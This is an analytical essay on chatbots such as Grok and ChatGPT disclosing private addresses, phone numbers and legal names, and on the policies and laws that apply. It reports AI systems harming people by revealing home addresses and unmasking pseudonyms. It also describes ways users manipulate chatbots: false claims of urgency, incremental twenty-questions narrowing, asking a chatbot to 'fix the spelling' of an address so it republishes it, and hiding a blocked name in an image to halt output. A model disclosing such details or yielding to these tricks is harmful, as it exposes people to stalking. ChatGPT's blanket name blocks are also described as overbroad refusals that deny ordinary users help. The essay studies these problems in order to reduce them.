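The harm done by the second answer is also debatable. Sherman accepts that a violent person could find the same sites through a search engine, and he blames data brokers for selling the addresses, but he argues that a chatbot makes the instructions easier to get and follow. However, people who want to remove their own address from people-search sites also need to know which sites to contact. If a chatbot refused to name them, a stalking victim would have more trouble getting their address removed, and the stalker could probably still find a site with an ordinary search.

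A better rule would take the rest of the conversation into account. A user who asks how to remove a listing should get the names of the companies, but if that user has just been refused an individual's address, the chatbot has reason to be more careful. A stalker could get around this by opening a new chat and claiming to be worried about their own privacy, but the rule would at least keep a chatbot from undoing its refusal in the next message.

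### One more clue

Futurism's weakest results came from people who shared a name with somebody else. In about a third of the tests, Grok returned details of the wrong people. Chen and colleagues got much more accurate profiles from their auditing agent, but they assumed that the stranger knew the target's affiliation as well as their name. The comparison is rough because the two tests differed in other ways, but a workplace is often enough to distinguish one person from others with the same name, and Grok was asking its users for this sort of detail.

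A common name protects someone only until a user gives the chatbot a second fact about them, and a social media thread may already contain one. A user who tags a chatbot below someone's post shows it that person's account, a photograph and perhaps years of remarks about a job or a town.

Research on pseudonymous accounts suggests that people's remarks can be enough to identify them even without a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested language models on accounts whose correct matches the researchers already knew. One dataset paired users of the technology forum Hacker News with their LinkedIn profiles, and others paired separate sets of posts by the same Reddit user.

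In the best result, the system correctly matched 68% of accounts, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The strongest older method, which did not use a language model, found almost none at that level of accuracy. The system therefore seriously weakens the protection a pseudonym gives. Its errors are also serious, because about 100 of every 1,000 proposed matches would attach somebody's posts to the wrong person.

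These systems were built for the task, and the accounts had matches to find. An ordinary user asking a chatbot "who is this?" would probably do worse, particularly if the person behind the account had left few traces under their real name. There is no evidence that Grok exposed Dahl in this way. But the results undermine the common assumption that a pseudonym is safe as long as nobody leaks the real name.

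### What the companies changed

xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions in December 2025 and does not appear to have announced a fix. The Dahl disclosure became public about two months later, so whatever xAI may have changed after the address test did not stop Grok from revealing a performer's legal name.

Google's problem with phone numbers also continued after it was publicized. Guo's article, which included the Israeli engineer's case, appeared in May 2026, and Fernando's calls began in August. Google told the Spanish newspaper that its model might have hallucinated the number, but that explanation doesn't fix the problem. OpenAI's chatbot gave out the same number at least once. Meta AI appears in these tests only as one of the chatbots that refused Sherman's opening question, so there is no earlier failure to compare with later results.

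The closest thing to a retest of Grok came in May 2026, when the journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number (*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak, 2026). Grok refused, even after he repeatedly claimed it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Gemini and Perplexity also refused, though Perplexity gave out his username on the messaging app Signal.

ChatGPT gave Matt Novak a phone number he had used for many years before moving to Australia, along with an old address. Both seem to have come from a PDF of a public records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

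The 2016 document is a good example of practical obscurity. Hardly anyone would have thought to open a decade-old records request to find a journalist's phone number, and fewer would have known it existed. ChatGPT warned that it couldn't confirm whether the number was still active, but the warning would not have protected Novak if he had kept the number.

ChatGPT declined to give addresses in Futurism's December test but gave one in Novak's test in May. Grok had given addresses to almost anyone in the earlier test but refused to give Novak a phone number. These results don't establish that OpenAI had relaxed its rules or that xAI had tightened them. Novak tested only one person, a journalist with an unusually long public record, and he asked Grok for a phone number, whereas Futurism had asked for addresses. Grok also identified Novak as the person he was asking about, which may have affected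 its answer.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Gemini would not give out Novak's number, but when he entered a number that he shares freely and asked whose it was, Gemini named him. The other chatbots refused to answer that question too. Gemini's answer did no harm in this case, and such an answer could help someone identify an unknown caller. But it would also help an abusive former partner confirm that a new number belongs to the person who changed it to get away.

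Novak is not especially alarmed. He points out that American cities once delivered a book to every home listing nearly everyone's phone number and address, and he thinks people's ideas about privacy have changed. He is right that a listed address did not always seem intimate. But Grok's replies also included previous addresses and the names of a person's children, which phone books left out. Phone books also did not publish an address under a photo of someone's lawn for a million people to read.

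In April 2026, a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private phone number. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes continuing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. That research may provide more systematic evidence.

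A proper retest of Grok would need to use the same short prompts on its website and in public replies on X, repeat each prompt several times, and include more names than Futurism used. Even if Grok gave no current addresses for another 33 people, it would still be plausible that it gives them for about 9% of people, which would expose many homes on a service with millions of users.

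## Which rules apply when a chatbot gives out someone's details?

Suppose the landlord who dislikes Ruth Halloran stops posting her address himself. Under a post by Ledger Mouse, he tags the platform's own chatbot and asks who runs the account and where she lives. The chatbot answers with her name and street address. The chatbot's maker, the platform and the law all have rules about this, but most of them are written for human posters, so it is often unclear who has broken them.

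### What users may ask for

The main AI companies all forbid users to dox people. xAI, the maker of Grok, now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI (2026) lists "stalking, doxing, or phishing" in its acceptable use policy among the abuses for which users can lose their accounts. The company takes reports by email as well as through Grok, so Halloran could presumably complain without an account.

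Anthropic, which makes Claude, bans "sharing personal information without consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations* quotes a clause that also forbids users to "misuse, collect, solicit" private information such as "non-public contact details". The word "solicit" covers the landlord's question even if Claude refuses to answer it, but he could argue that a phone number on a people-search site is public and so falls outside the clause.

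Until November 2026, OpenAI barred attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private information without their authorization. This ban covered compiling a dossier as well as publishing one. OpenAI warns in the current version, *Usage policies* (2026), that people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access. Google's generative AI policy prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but Google can make exceptions when the public benefit outweighs the harm, which is similar to Meta's newsworthiness allowance.

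All of this works reasonably well against the landlord, who wants to frighten Halloran, but it fails when the user means no harm. The person who asked Grok about Dave Portnoy's mailbox wasn't trying to dox anybody, and nobody had asked for Siri Dahl's legal name when Grok first disclosed it. A company needs rules about what the model may say to prevent answers like those.

### What the model may say

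OpenAI publishes the most detailed rules of this kind in its Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, required the model to withhold people's private or sensitive details when a user asked for them, even if they could already be found on the internet. The Oversight Board had urged Meta to take this position on home addresses, and OpenAI applied it to private information in general. OpenAI made some allowance for public figures. For example, the model could give out a public official's office phone number but not a personal one.

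The spec also ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 version put "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, at the top (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's system messages came next, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. A privacy rule near the top should still apply when a user insists that getting someone's details is a matter of life and death.

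OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI now emphasizes "exposing private personal information" when it explains what root rules are meant to prevent. He dislikes the change because OpenAI gave less emphasis to physical harm in the same passage. For home addresses, the two concerns mostly overlap, since the main reason to withhold an address is that someone might go there to harm the person who lives there.

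OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organized around five values. Two of them, faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, conflict whenever a user wants an address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A compliment about a mailbox is a difficult case, unlike a user's announcement that he is a stalker.

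One rule in an earlier version of the spec works badly for public replies. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists sensitive personal data as "restricted content", which the model may transform when the user supplies it. This is sensible in a private chat, because someone who pastes in a letter for translation already has the information in it. But in a public feed, the landlord could paste in Halloran's address, ask the chatbot to fix the spelling, and have it republish the address under its own name.

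Anthropic has relied more on the model's judgment. In an archived privacy notice, it described principles that protect privacy, "particularly of non-public figures". One was to choose the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". The newer *Claude's Constitution* (2026) aims to give Claude good values "in the same way that a person can have good personal values". It includes individual privacy and people's access to information among the interests Claude should weigh.

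The choice between these approaches involves much the same trade-offs as the choice between Meta's rule on addresses and X's. A model that weighs each case can help someone find an heir and refuse to help a stalker, but only if it can tell the two requests apart, and a good liar can deceive it.

Google and xAI have published less that applies to addresses. In its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, Google said the model should not reveal personally identifiable information "that can lead to harm" and gave Social Security numbers as the example. It isn't obvious that this would cover a wrong phone number in a customer service answer.

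xAI's 2025 model cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and safeguards, mentioned filters for requests about subjects such as biological weapons and self-harm. Harrison Dupré noted in her report on Grok that the listed categories did not expressly include doxxing. xAI therefore told its users not to dox people, but had not publicly committed Grok to the same rule.

### How a rule reaches the answer

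A company can put such a rule into effect at several stages, starting with the selection of training data. OpenAI (2025) reported that it excludes "personal data aggregators" from its training data, which should include people-search sites. It also removes duplicate text, which helps because models tend to memorize repeated text. These steps make a model less likely to recall personal details from training, but it can still retrieve them from people-search sites unless the company also blocks those sites in the model's search tool.

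The next stage is training the model's behavior. Anthropic had a model compare possible answers against a written principle, then trained Claude toward the better one. Its stated aim was to stop Claude from repeating personal data "incidentally captured in training data, even if prompted", which again concerns recall from training. Users' ratings can also shape behavior. xAI reserves the right to use ratings of Grok's answers to improve its service, according to its privacy policy as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. A stalker who gives an accurate address a thumbs-up could therefore encourage Grok to disclose addresses.

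Companies also give a finished model standing instructions with every conversation, and they can change these quickly. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI removed an instruction telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A company could just as easily add an instruction never to state a home address in a public reply, though a model may not always follow it.

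OpenAI's ranking gives no authority to instructions in retrieved web pages, so the model doesn't have to reveal something because a page tells it to. But the model may still repeat facts from the page, so a people-search listing can lead it to disclose someone's details without containing any instructions.

Finally, software can check an answer before anyone sees it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. Developers can download and run it. A check like this could catch an address that got past every earlier stage. It would have helped Fernando less, because software can't tell whose phone number it is from the digits alone.

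None of these stages is reliable. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. ChatGPT disclosed personal information to Matt Novak two years after OpenAI first told its models that information wasn't automatically acceptable to share because it was online. Novak was asking about himself, but ChatGPT had no good way to verify that. OpenAI's published rule was stricter than xAI's, but ChatGPT did worse than Grok in Novak's test.

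### Who is responsible for an output

OpenAI's 2025 spec describes one risk as a model sharing inaccurate, damaging information about a person "that may get amplified through social media", and treats this as an error by the model. SpaceXSI's contract with its users assigns responsibility very differently.

Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), "User Content" includes both what a user types and what Grok generates in response, and the user accepts liability for both. Users also agree to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use of the service. Read literally, these terms could make a user pay for a lawsuit over a stranger's address that Grok gave in response to an innocent question.

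Those terms apply to Grok's own website and app, where Futurism ran its 33 tests. Grok on X comes under X's terms instead. X changed its terms in January 2026 to make users responsible for AI inputs and outputs too, according to CryptoRank's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission*.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Halloran hasn't agreed to these terms, so they can't take away any claim she has against SpaceXSI or X. At most, they let the company try to recover its costs from the landlord afterward. The terms are also hard to apply to Grokipedia, the company's AI-generated encyclopedia, because SpaceXSI excludes Grokipedia's output from "User Content". If an article there gave a private person's address, the company couldn't use this clause to hold a reader responsible.

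### Do the platform's rules bind its own chatbot?

Meta says its Community Standards apply to all content, including content generated by AI. The standards clearly cover a user who posts an AI-written message containing Halloran's address. It is less clear whether they cover a reply from Meta AI, which no user wrote. Meta has a separate internal document for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters revealed in August 2025. The document's existence suggests that Meta's staff don't simply apply the public standards to the chatbot, though those standards may still be relevant.

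X has a stronger textual reason to apply its rules, because its privacy rules restrict what account holders may post and Grok replies from its own account. A user could report one of Grok's answers and a reviewer could delete it, as with any other reply in the thread. That doesn't establish whether X regards Grok as bound by its privacy policy. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI announced that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. xAI was making a promise about how it would manage its product, and it did not mention personal information.

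X suspended Grok's account once, briefly, in August 2025. Grok gave several conflicting explanations, and Musk called the suspension "a dumb error", so it isn't a precedent for punishing a chatbot.

Even a deliberate suspension would make little sense as a punishment, because a chatbot doesn't learn from having its account locked. The measures that could work are changing the model or its instructions, restricting what it can search, or turning off public replies, but neither company's privacy policy provides for any of these.

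X has preferred to punish the user. When people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women in early January 2026, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Later that month it also restricted Grok's image features, accepting in practice that it had to change the product as well as discipline its users. It has made no comparable announcement about addresses.

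It is also untested whether Halloran, or a friend with an account, could take a Meta AI reply to the Oversight Board. Meta could refer such a case itself, as it did with the disabled account. Such a case would show whether Meta thinks its rule on home addresses applies to the company itself.

### What X itself discloses

In November 2025, X itself disclosed information it held about its users by adding country labels to their profiles. If a user had worked out an anonymous activist's country and posted it, X could at least have considered whether the post threatened the activist's safety, but its own disclosure never went through that process.

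A country is far less precise than an address, and X had the respectable aim of helping readers spot foreign accounts posing as local ones. Users could choose to show a region instead of a country. But X displayed information about all its users at once, and some of it was wrong. Soon after the launch, X withdrew a field showing where each account had been created because it was unreliable for older accounts. The mistake came from the system that produced all the labels, so X couldn't fix it by correcting one post, as a person who publishes an error can.

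The same companies can also pass information to the chatbot. When users sign in to Grok's website with their X accounts, SpaceXSI's terms let it import their location information and post history. The history can include posts involving accounts "(public or protected) that you can view". Only approved followers can read a protected account's posts. If Halloran protected her Ledger Mouse account, a follower who signed in this way could apparently still pass her posts to SpaceXSI, and she would have no say in it. The terms don't establish that Grok would show those posts to anyone else.

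### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, called the "controller". The regulation has no general exemption for information that has already been published. In a 2014 case against Google, the EU's highest court held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data in its results. The search engine may have to remove results from searches for a person's name even if the original page is lawful and stays online.

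Personal data must be accurate, and people can demand that it be corrected or erased, but chatbots make this difficult. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could only block all information about him, including things the public might have good reason to know.

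In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a man who ChatGPT had said was convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT had since gained the ability to search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

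In May 2024, a task force of Europe's national data protection authorities rejected part of the industry's defense. It concluded that OpenAI can't excuse a breach of data protection law by arguing that compliance is technically impossible. It also objected to companies using their terms to transfer responsibility for data protection to users, which weakens the case for a clause like SpaceXSI's.

Whether a language model "contains" personal data is still disputed. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority said that a language model stores no personal data, so a right to erasure would apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, decided that the answer depends on the model, and that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it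 is insignificant. Subramani and colleagues extracted memorized contact details from Pythia, so it would be hard to claim that a similar model is anonymous.

Halloran may not need to win that argument, because the danger to her comes from the output. If she asks SpaceXSI to stop Grok from giving out her address, the company could block the address without retraining the model. Blocking her whole name would be cruder, like Reddit's filter in 2021. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped abruptly whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name that many people share. OpenAI said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

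The accuracy rule would help the Norwegian man but not Halloran, whose address is correct. She would have to argue that the company has no lawful basis for giving her address to strangers, or object to its doing so. The company would probably claim a "legitimate interest" in answering questions, which must be weighed against hers. It is hard to see what would outweigh her safety, but no leading ruling applies that test to a chatbot that discloses a true home address. Anthropic's *Model training notice* acknowledges that people who have never registered for its services may have privacy rights over data used in training, so she wouldn't need an account to make the request.

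Two court decisions point in her favor. In December 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a Romanian case about a fake advertisement that offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. It held that the site's operator was also a controller and couldn't use the legal shield for hosts of user content to avoid its data protection duties. If a site can be responsible for an advertisement that a stranger placed, it should be harder for a company to disown an answer from its own chatbot.

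The other decision was a preliminary order from a Hamburg court in September 2025. Grok had falsely claimed on X that a campaign group received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement, even though a chatbot had written it, and ordered the company to stop making it. The order doesn't settle the law, because it is preliminary, and it concerned a false claim about an organization rather than someone's personal details.

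Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU, has opened two inquiries into Grok that involve personal data, but neither began over a disclosed address or an unmasked pseudonym. The April 2025 inquiry concerned X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and the February 2026 inquiry concerned sexualized images of real people. The training inquiry could still matter to Halloran, because limits on training with public posts would also limit what Grok can reproduce about the people who wrote them.

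### Section 230 and American privacy claims

If Halloran sued in the United States, her first obstacle would be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". It is settled that if the landlord types her address into a post, Section 230 protects X from nearly any privacy claim over the post.

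People disagree about whether Section 230 protects X or SpaceXSI when Grok writes someone's address. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and a chatbot that composes a sentence seems to be doing at least part of that. In February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can generate content that goes beyond picking, choosing or digesting what others have written, and that such content "is not protected". His remark during argument isn't binding, but Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said they don't think it covers chatbots.

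The companies' counterargument is strongest when a chatbot only retrieves information. If Grok quotes a people-search listing word for word and links to it, the information came from the data broker, much like a search result. The argument weakens as the chatbot adds more to what it retrieves. In Futurism's tests, Grok appeared to combine several sources, then presented a conclusion that may not have been in any of them. If Grok infers that Ledger Mouse is Halloran from her remarks about rents and prescriptions, no other provider supplied that fact. A court could reasonably protect the companies when Grok quotes a listing but not when it makes an inference like this.

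Without immunity, SpaceXSI could be sued, but Halloran would still need a law that it had broken. The traditional American claim for publicizing private facts is a poor fit for her case. It requires wide publicity, which a reply in a busy thread might satisfy but an answer in a private chat would not. It also generally excludes facts already in public records, and her address is in a licensing register. The defense that information was already public is much stronger under American law than under the GDPR. California's consumer privacy law, for example, has extended its definition of personal information to AI systems that can output it, but exempts much of what is "publicly available".

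Amy Boyer's case offers a more promising approach. After her murder, her mother sued Docusearch, the broker that had sold Boyer's work address to her killer. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker who sells information about someone must take reasonable care not to expose that person to an unreasonable risk of harm, because stalking is a foreseeable result. Under this duty of care, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the broker intended harm or that the address was secret.

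That reasoning is untested for chatbots. Docusearch sold a particular woman's details to a particular client, whereas a chatbot answers millions of questions, many of them for free. But a company that reads in the press that its chatbot gives out home addresses can foresee the danger about as well as Docusearch could. It also controls the product and loses very little when the chatbot refuses.

Disclaimers would be less useful when a chatbot gives out someone's details than they are in defamation cases. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false accusation of embezzlement generated by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI warns users that the chatbot's answers may be wrong. SpaceXSI gives similar warnings in its terms. These warnings might make a reader doubt an accusation, but a stalker who is given an address can go there to check it.

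### Laws that require intent

Several places have passed laws specifically against doxxing. Most require proof of what the publisher intended. This requirement sensibly protects people who post an address innocently, but it also makes the laws hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no intention that a court would recognize.

| Place | What the law requires, in brief |
|---|---|
| California | Intent to put the person in reasonable fear, and a purpose of causing imminent harassment or injury by a third party |
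| Netherlands | An aim of frightening the person, causing serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work |
| Germany | Publication in a way suited, and evidently meant, to expose the person to certain crimes |
| Hong Kong | Intent to cause specified harm, or recklessness about causing it |
| Australia | Release in a way that reasonable people would consider menacing or harassing |

The landlord is the obvious defendant in all of these places. He wanted Halloran exposed and used the chatbot to do it. A court might treat the chatbot as his tool, as if he had hired someone to put up posters. His lawyer would reply that he only asked a question and that the company's software published the answer. No leading case settles which argument is right.

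If an innocent user gets the same answer, laws that require intent seem to apply to no one, since the company presumably meant no harm either. Hong Kong's recklessness standard is the most likely to cover the company, because prosecutors could argue that the company knew its chatbot was disclosing addresses and left it running. Australia's test depends on how reasonable people would regard the release, so it might cover an address posted in a thread full of threats but probably not one given in a cheerful reply about a mailbox.

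New Jersey's Daniel's Law largely avoids the problem. It lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. The company has ten business days to comply and can owe at least $1,000 for each violation. The law is named after a federal judge's son who was murdered at the family's home in 2020. A federal judge upheld it in November 2024, after interpreting it to make companies liable only if they were negligent, and data brokers appealed.

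It appears unsettled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a disclosure under Daniel's Law, but the law's system of notice and a deadline suits chatbots better than a test of intent does. A judge could send SpaceXSI a notice, wait ten business days and then check whether Grok gives out the address. Halloran couldn't use this process, because the New Jersey law doesn't cover pharmacists.

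## Which lessons carry over to a chatbot in a social feed?

Because so little of the law is settled, companies mostly decide for themselves what their chatbots may tell a thread's readers about somebody. They have learned a good deal from policing posts, but some of those lessons apply only to posts written by people.

### Published addresses and big audiences

The Oversight Board wanted to protect addresses that were already public because finding them in records takes effort, while a post can show them to a large audience. A chatbot reduces that effort further, since the person asking may need only a name.

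The audience for a chatbot's replies in a social feed varies widely. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, sampled public exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025 and found that half of its replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. The reply that gave Dave Portnoy's address had more than 1.3 million views.

Suppose three million people read a post containing someone's address, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of acting on it, for example by turning up at the house. On average, three readers will act. The chance that none does is 0.999999^3,000,000, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

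| Readers | Each reader's chance of acting | Chance of at least one act |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.002% |
| 1.3 million | 1 in a million | 73% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 95% |
| 3 million | 1 in 10 million | 26% |
| 3 million | 1 in 100 million | 3% |

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the table shows how much the chance depends on it. One person can also account for several views. If three million views came from one million people, the chance would fall to 63%.

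Differences in how dangerous readers are matter less. Even if most would never act and a few very well might, the chance that someone acts is still at least 95%, as long as the average chance per reader stays at one in a million and readers decide independently.

The assumption most likely to fail is that readers act independently, because angry people encourage each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody organizes a campaign against the resident. If that happens, each reader's chance of acting on the address rises to ten in a million. Otherwise, nobody acts. The average number of people who act is unchanged, but the chance that at least one person does drops from 95% to about 10%. When there is a campaign, about thirty people act.

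A chatbot's private answer has only one reader, but someone who asks for a stranger's address is more likely to misuse it than someone who happens to see it in a feed. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask privately mean harm, compared with one in a million random people. A private answer is then fifty times as likely to reach someone who means harm as a public reply seen by twenty random people. A huge audience is a reason for extra care in public, but a company can't safely relax its rule against sharing addresses when the chat is private.

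In January 2026, X stopped Grok's public account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, as The New York Times (2026) reported. X can evidently set separate rules for the public account, but for home addresses, the rules on the app and website need to be just as strict.

### Twenty questions

A strict ban on sharing home addresses does less harm when it applies to a chatbot than when it applies to users' posts. If Meta removes a birthday invitation because it contains a friend's address, it deletes something a person wrote. A chatbot that declines to give the address removes nobody's post, and the person who asked can look elsewhere.

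However, the ban has to cover more for a chatbot than for a post, because people can keep questioning a chatbot. If each answer halves the possibilities, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one home among a million. Users in a thread can do this together without planning to. One might ask which town a woman lives in, another might ask whether she lives north of the river, and a third might post a picture of a street and ask whether she lives there.

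A chatbot shouldn't confirm or rule out guesses about where a private person lives, and any software that checks its replies needs access to its earlier replies in the same thread. The chatbot will sometimes look silly, for example if it won't say whether a woman lives in Ohio when her profile says she does. A company could make an exception and allow it to repeat what her profile currently shows.

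### What a good reason is worth

A platform that judges doxxing by the poster's purpose can use the post as evidence. If a landlord posts an address next to a threat, a reviewer can see his intent. A question to a chatbot usually reveals less, since a florist, a reporter and a stalker could all type "where does she live?" A chatbot in a social feed can also read the thread, but beyond that it has only the asker's explanation, which could be made up.

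Meta has the same worry about posters who pretend to be protesting. It also told the Oversight Board that good intent "does not mitigate the risk to the individual whose information is shared". This applies even more to a chatbot's public reply, because everyone else in the thread gets the address too. The user who admired Portnoy's mailbox may well have been sincere, but the other million viewers could also see the address.

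The purpose of a request can still be a reason to withhold information. If people in a thread are threatening a councillor, the chatbot can reasonably withhold even an office number that it would normally provide. But it shouldn't give out a home address in response to a sympathetic story.

A user's reason for asking can also help the chatbot suggest an alternative. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for the personal cell phone number of Toronto's mayor. The model declines, but offers to help the user reach the mayor through official channels if the user explains the purpose. A user who lies about the purpose would only get help using those official channels.

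### Seven replies a second

No team of specialists could weigh the public interest in every Grok reply that mentions a person. Meta's specialists granted 44 newsworthiness allowances in the year to June 2025. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of requests over the three months they studied. At that rate, Grok would have posted roughly 4.4 million replies that week.

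A chatbot probably doesn't need an allowance for newsworthy information. Platforms have one for posts because removing a news report can hide something the public should see, but a chatbot's answer is closer to research than to a report. A journalist who wants to show that a minister secretly owns a house can search the land registry, write the story and ask for an allowance for her own post. The accusation then comes from someone who has checked it and can answer for it.

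Some exceptions are simple enough to write down in advance, and those can apply to chatbots. Examples include official residences and the published contact details of a public office.

This arrangement is hard on reporters at small papers and volunteers who investigate local corruption. They may have no database subscriptions or research staff, so a chatbot that finds property records in seconds would help them a great deal. A company could offer vetted journalists a separate tool with fewer restrictions, but it would have to decide who counts as a journalist, which Reddit never found easy.

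### Checking first, and counting failures

Companies should check a chatbot's replies before posting them, rather than wait for complaints as platforms mostly do with users' posts. Platforms wait because users write the posts, and checking each one before publication would slow down conversation and give the company a veto over what people say. These objections are much weaker for a chatbot's reply, because the company's own software writes it and hardly anyone will notice if it arrives a second later.

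Grok leaves more than a third of requests unanswered, so its users are already used to getting no reply. X limits how often people can call Grok, particularly if they don't pay, which means a missing reply isn't evidence of a privacy check. But the missing replies do suggest that X could occasionally withhold one without much complaint.

A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of Grok's replies would stop about 88,000 harmless ones a week. Wrongly flagging posts silences people, but a chatbot's software can have the model rewrite the draft without the address. Somebody asking about a restaurant might then have to look up the street number, and the company could avoid even that by allowing addresses taken from a business's own website.

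Names are much harder to check than street addresses, which have a recognizable form. Siri Dahl's legal name looks like anybody else's. But the company has an advantage over a moderator, because it can see the question, the draft and any pages the chatbot fetched. Software could look for drafts that attach a new name to a pseudonym. It would still miss some, so people also need a way to report a reply.

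Strikes work only if the poster wants to keep the account. A platform could also give strikes to people who ask a chatbot for addresses, which makes sense for a man who asks ten times where the same woman lives. But strikes can't prevent disclosures that no user intended, such as the disclosure of Portnoy's address or Dahl's name.

The record of violations is the part of the strike system worth keeping. A platform could count its chatbot's confirmed disclosures as it counts a user's violations, and promise in advance to turn off public answers about private individuals when the count reaches a set number. This would give the managers who want people to use the chatbot a reason to prevent disclosures.

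### The owner's interest

That promise is hard to trust because the company itself would judge whether it had kept it. Outsiders could see when Twitter adopted the live-location rule that protected its owner, because its policy page was public. A chatbot's owner can add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions, which the public may never see. So the suspicion that rules follow the owner's interests is, if anything, more reasonable for chatbots.

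Those interests don't all favor disclosure. Users like getting answers, but a person who threatens to sue gives the company a reason to say nothing about that person. Neither has much to do with how dangerous an answer would be.

Chatbots give outsiders one new way to detect favoritism. Researchers can ask a chatbot for the home addresses of its owner, the owner's critics and a few hundred consenting volunteers, using the same wording for each person, and compare how often it refuses. This test wouldn't work on moderators, because nobody can make them judge the same post a thousand times with a different name in it. The researchers would need to record only whether the chatbot refused and discard any addresses it gave. A company that knew about the test could prepare for it, so they would have to vary the names and wording from one test to the next.

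### ChatGPT's blocked names

Deleting a chatbot's reply doesn't stop the next user from asking the same question, as Dahl discovered. At the other extreme, a company can prevent its chatbot from mentioning a person at all.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from writing several people's names. Soon after users noticed the block on "David Mayer" in late November 2024, they found that ChatGPT also stopped mid-response at the names of Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that cut off the model's output before it reached the user. The names worked normally in OpenAI's developer tools, which suggests that the model itself could write them.

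Brian Hood's name was probably the first that OpenAI filtered from ChatGPT's output. Hood is an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT had generated text saying he went to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley, a law professor. It set the claim on a trip to Alaska that never took place and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. Turley did not sue OpenAI or hear from the company. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals in question".

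OpenAI would not discuss individual cases. In The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a spokesman said that ChatGPT might leave out some information about people "to protect their privacy". That explanation doesn't fit Hood and Turley well, because they had complained about falsehoods. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats, which fits Hood better than Turley.

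Whatever the motive, the blocks were a bad remedy. Hood held public office, and his constituents could no longer use ChatGPT to learn what he did in office, or even that he had been the whistleblower in the scandal. The filter also affected everyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who has a student called David Mayer and wants help sorting a class list.

The blocks were also easy to misuse. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that he could halt a ChatGPT session with an image containing "David Mayer" in barely legible lettering. Ars Technica suggested that someone could add a blocked name to a website to keep ChatGPT from reading it. This trick would be worse in a social feed, where anyone could protect a false post from fact-checking by putting a blocked name in it. Fact-checking accounts for about a fifth of the exchanges with Grok that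 Mei and colleagues studied.

OpenAI lifted the mistaken block on "David Mayer" within days but kept some of the others for much longer. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, still couldn't get ChatGPT to discuss Turley in April 2025. It is unclear when OpenAI removed the remaining blocks, or whether it has removed them all.

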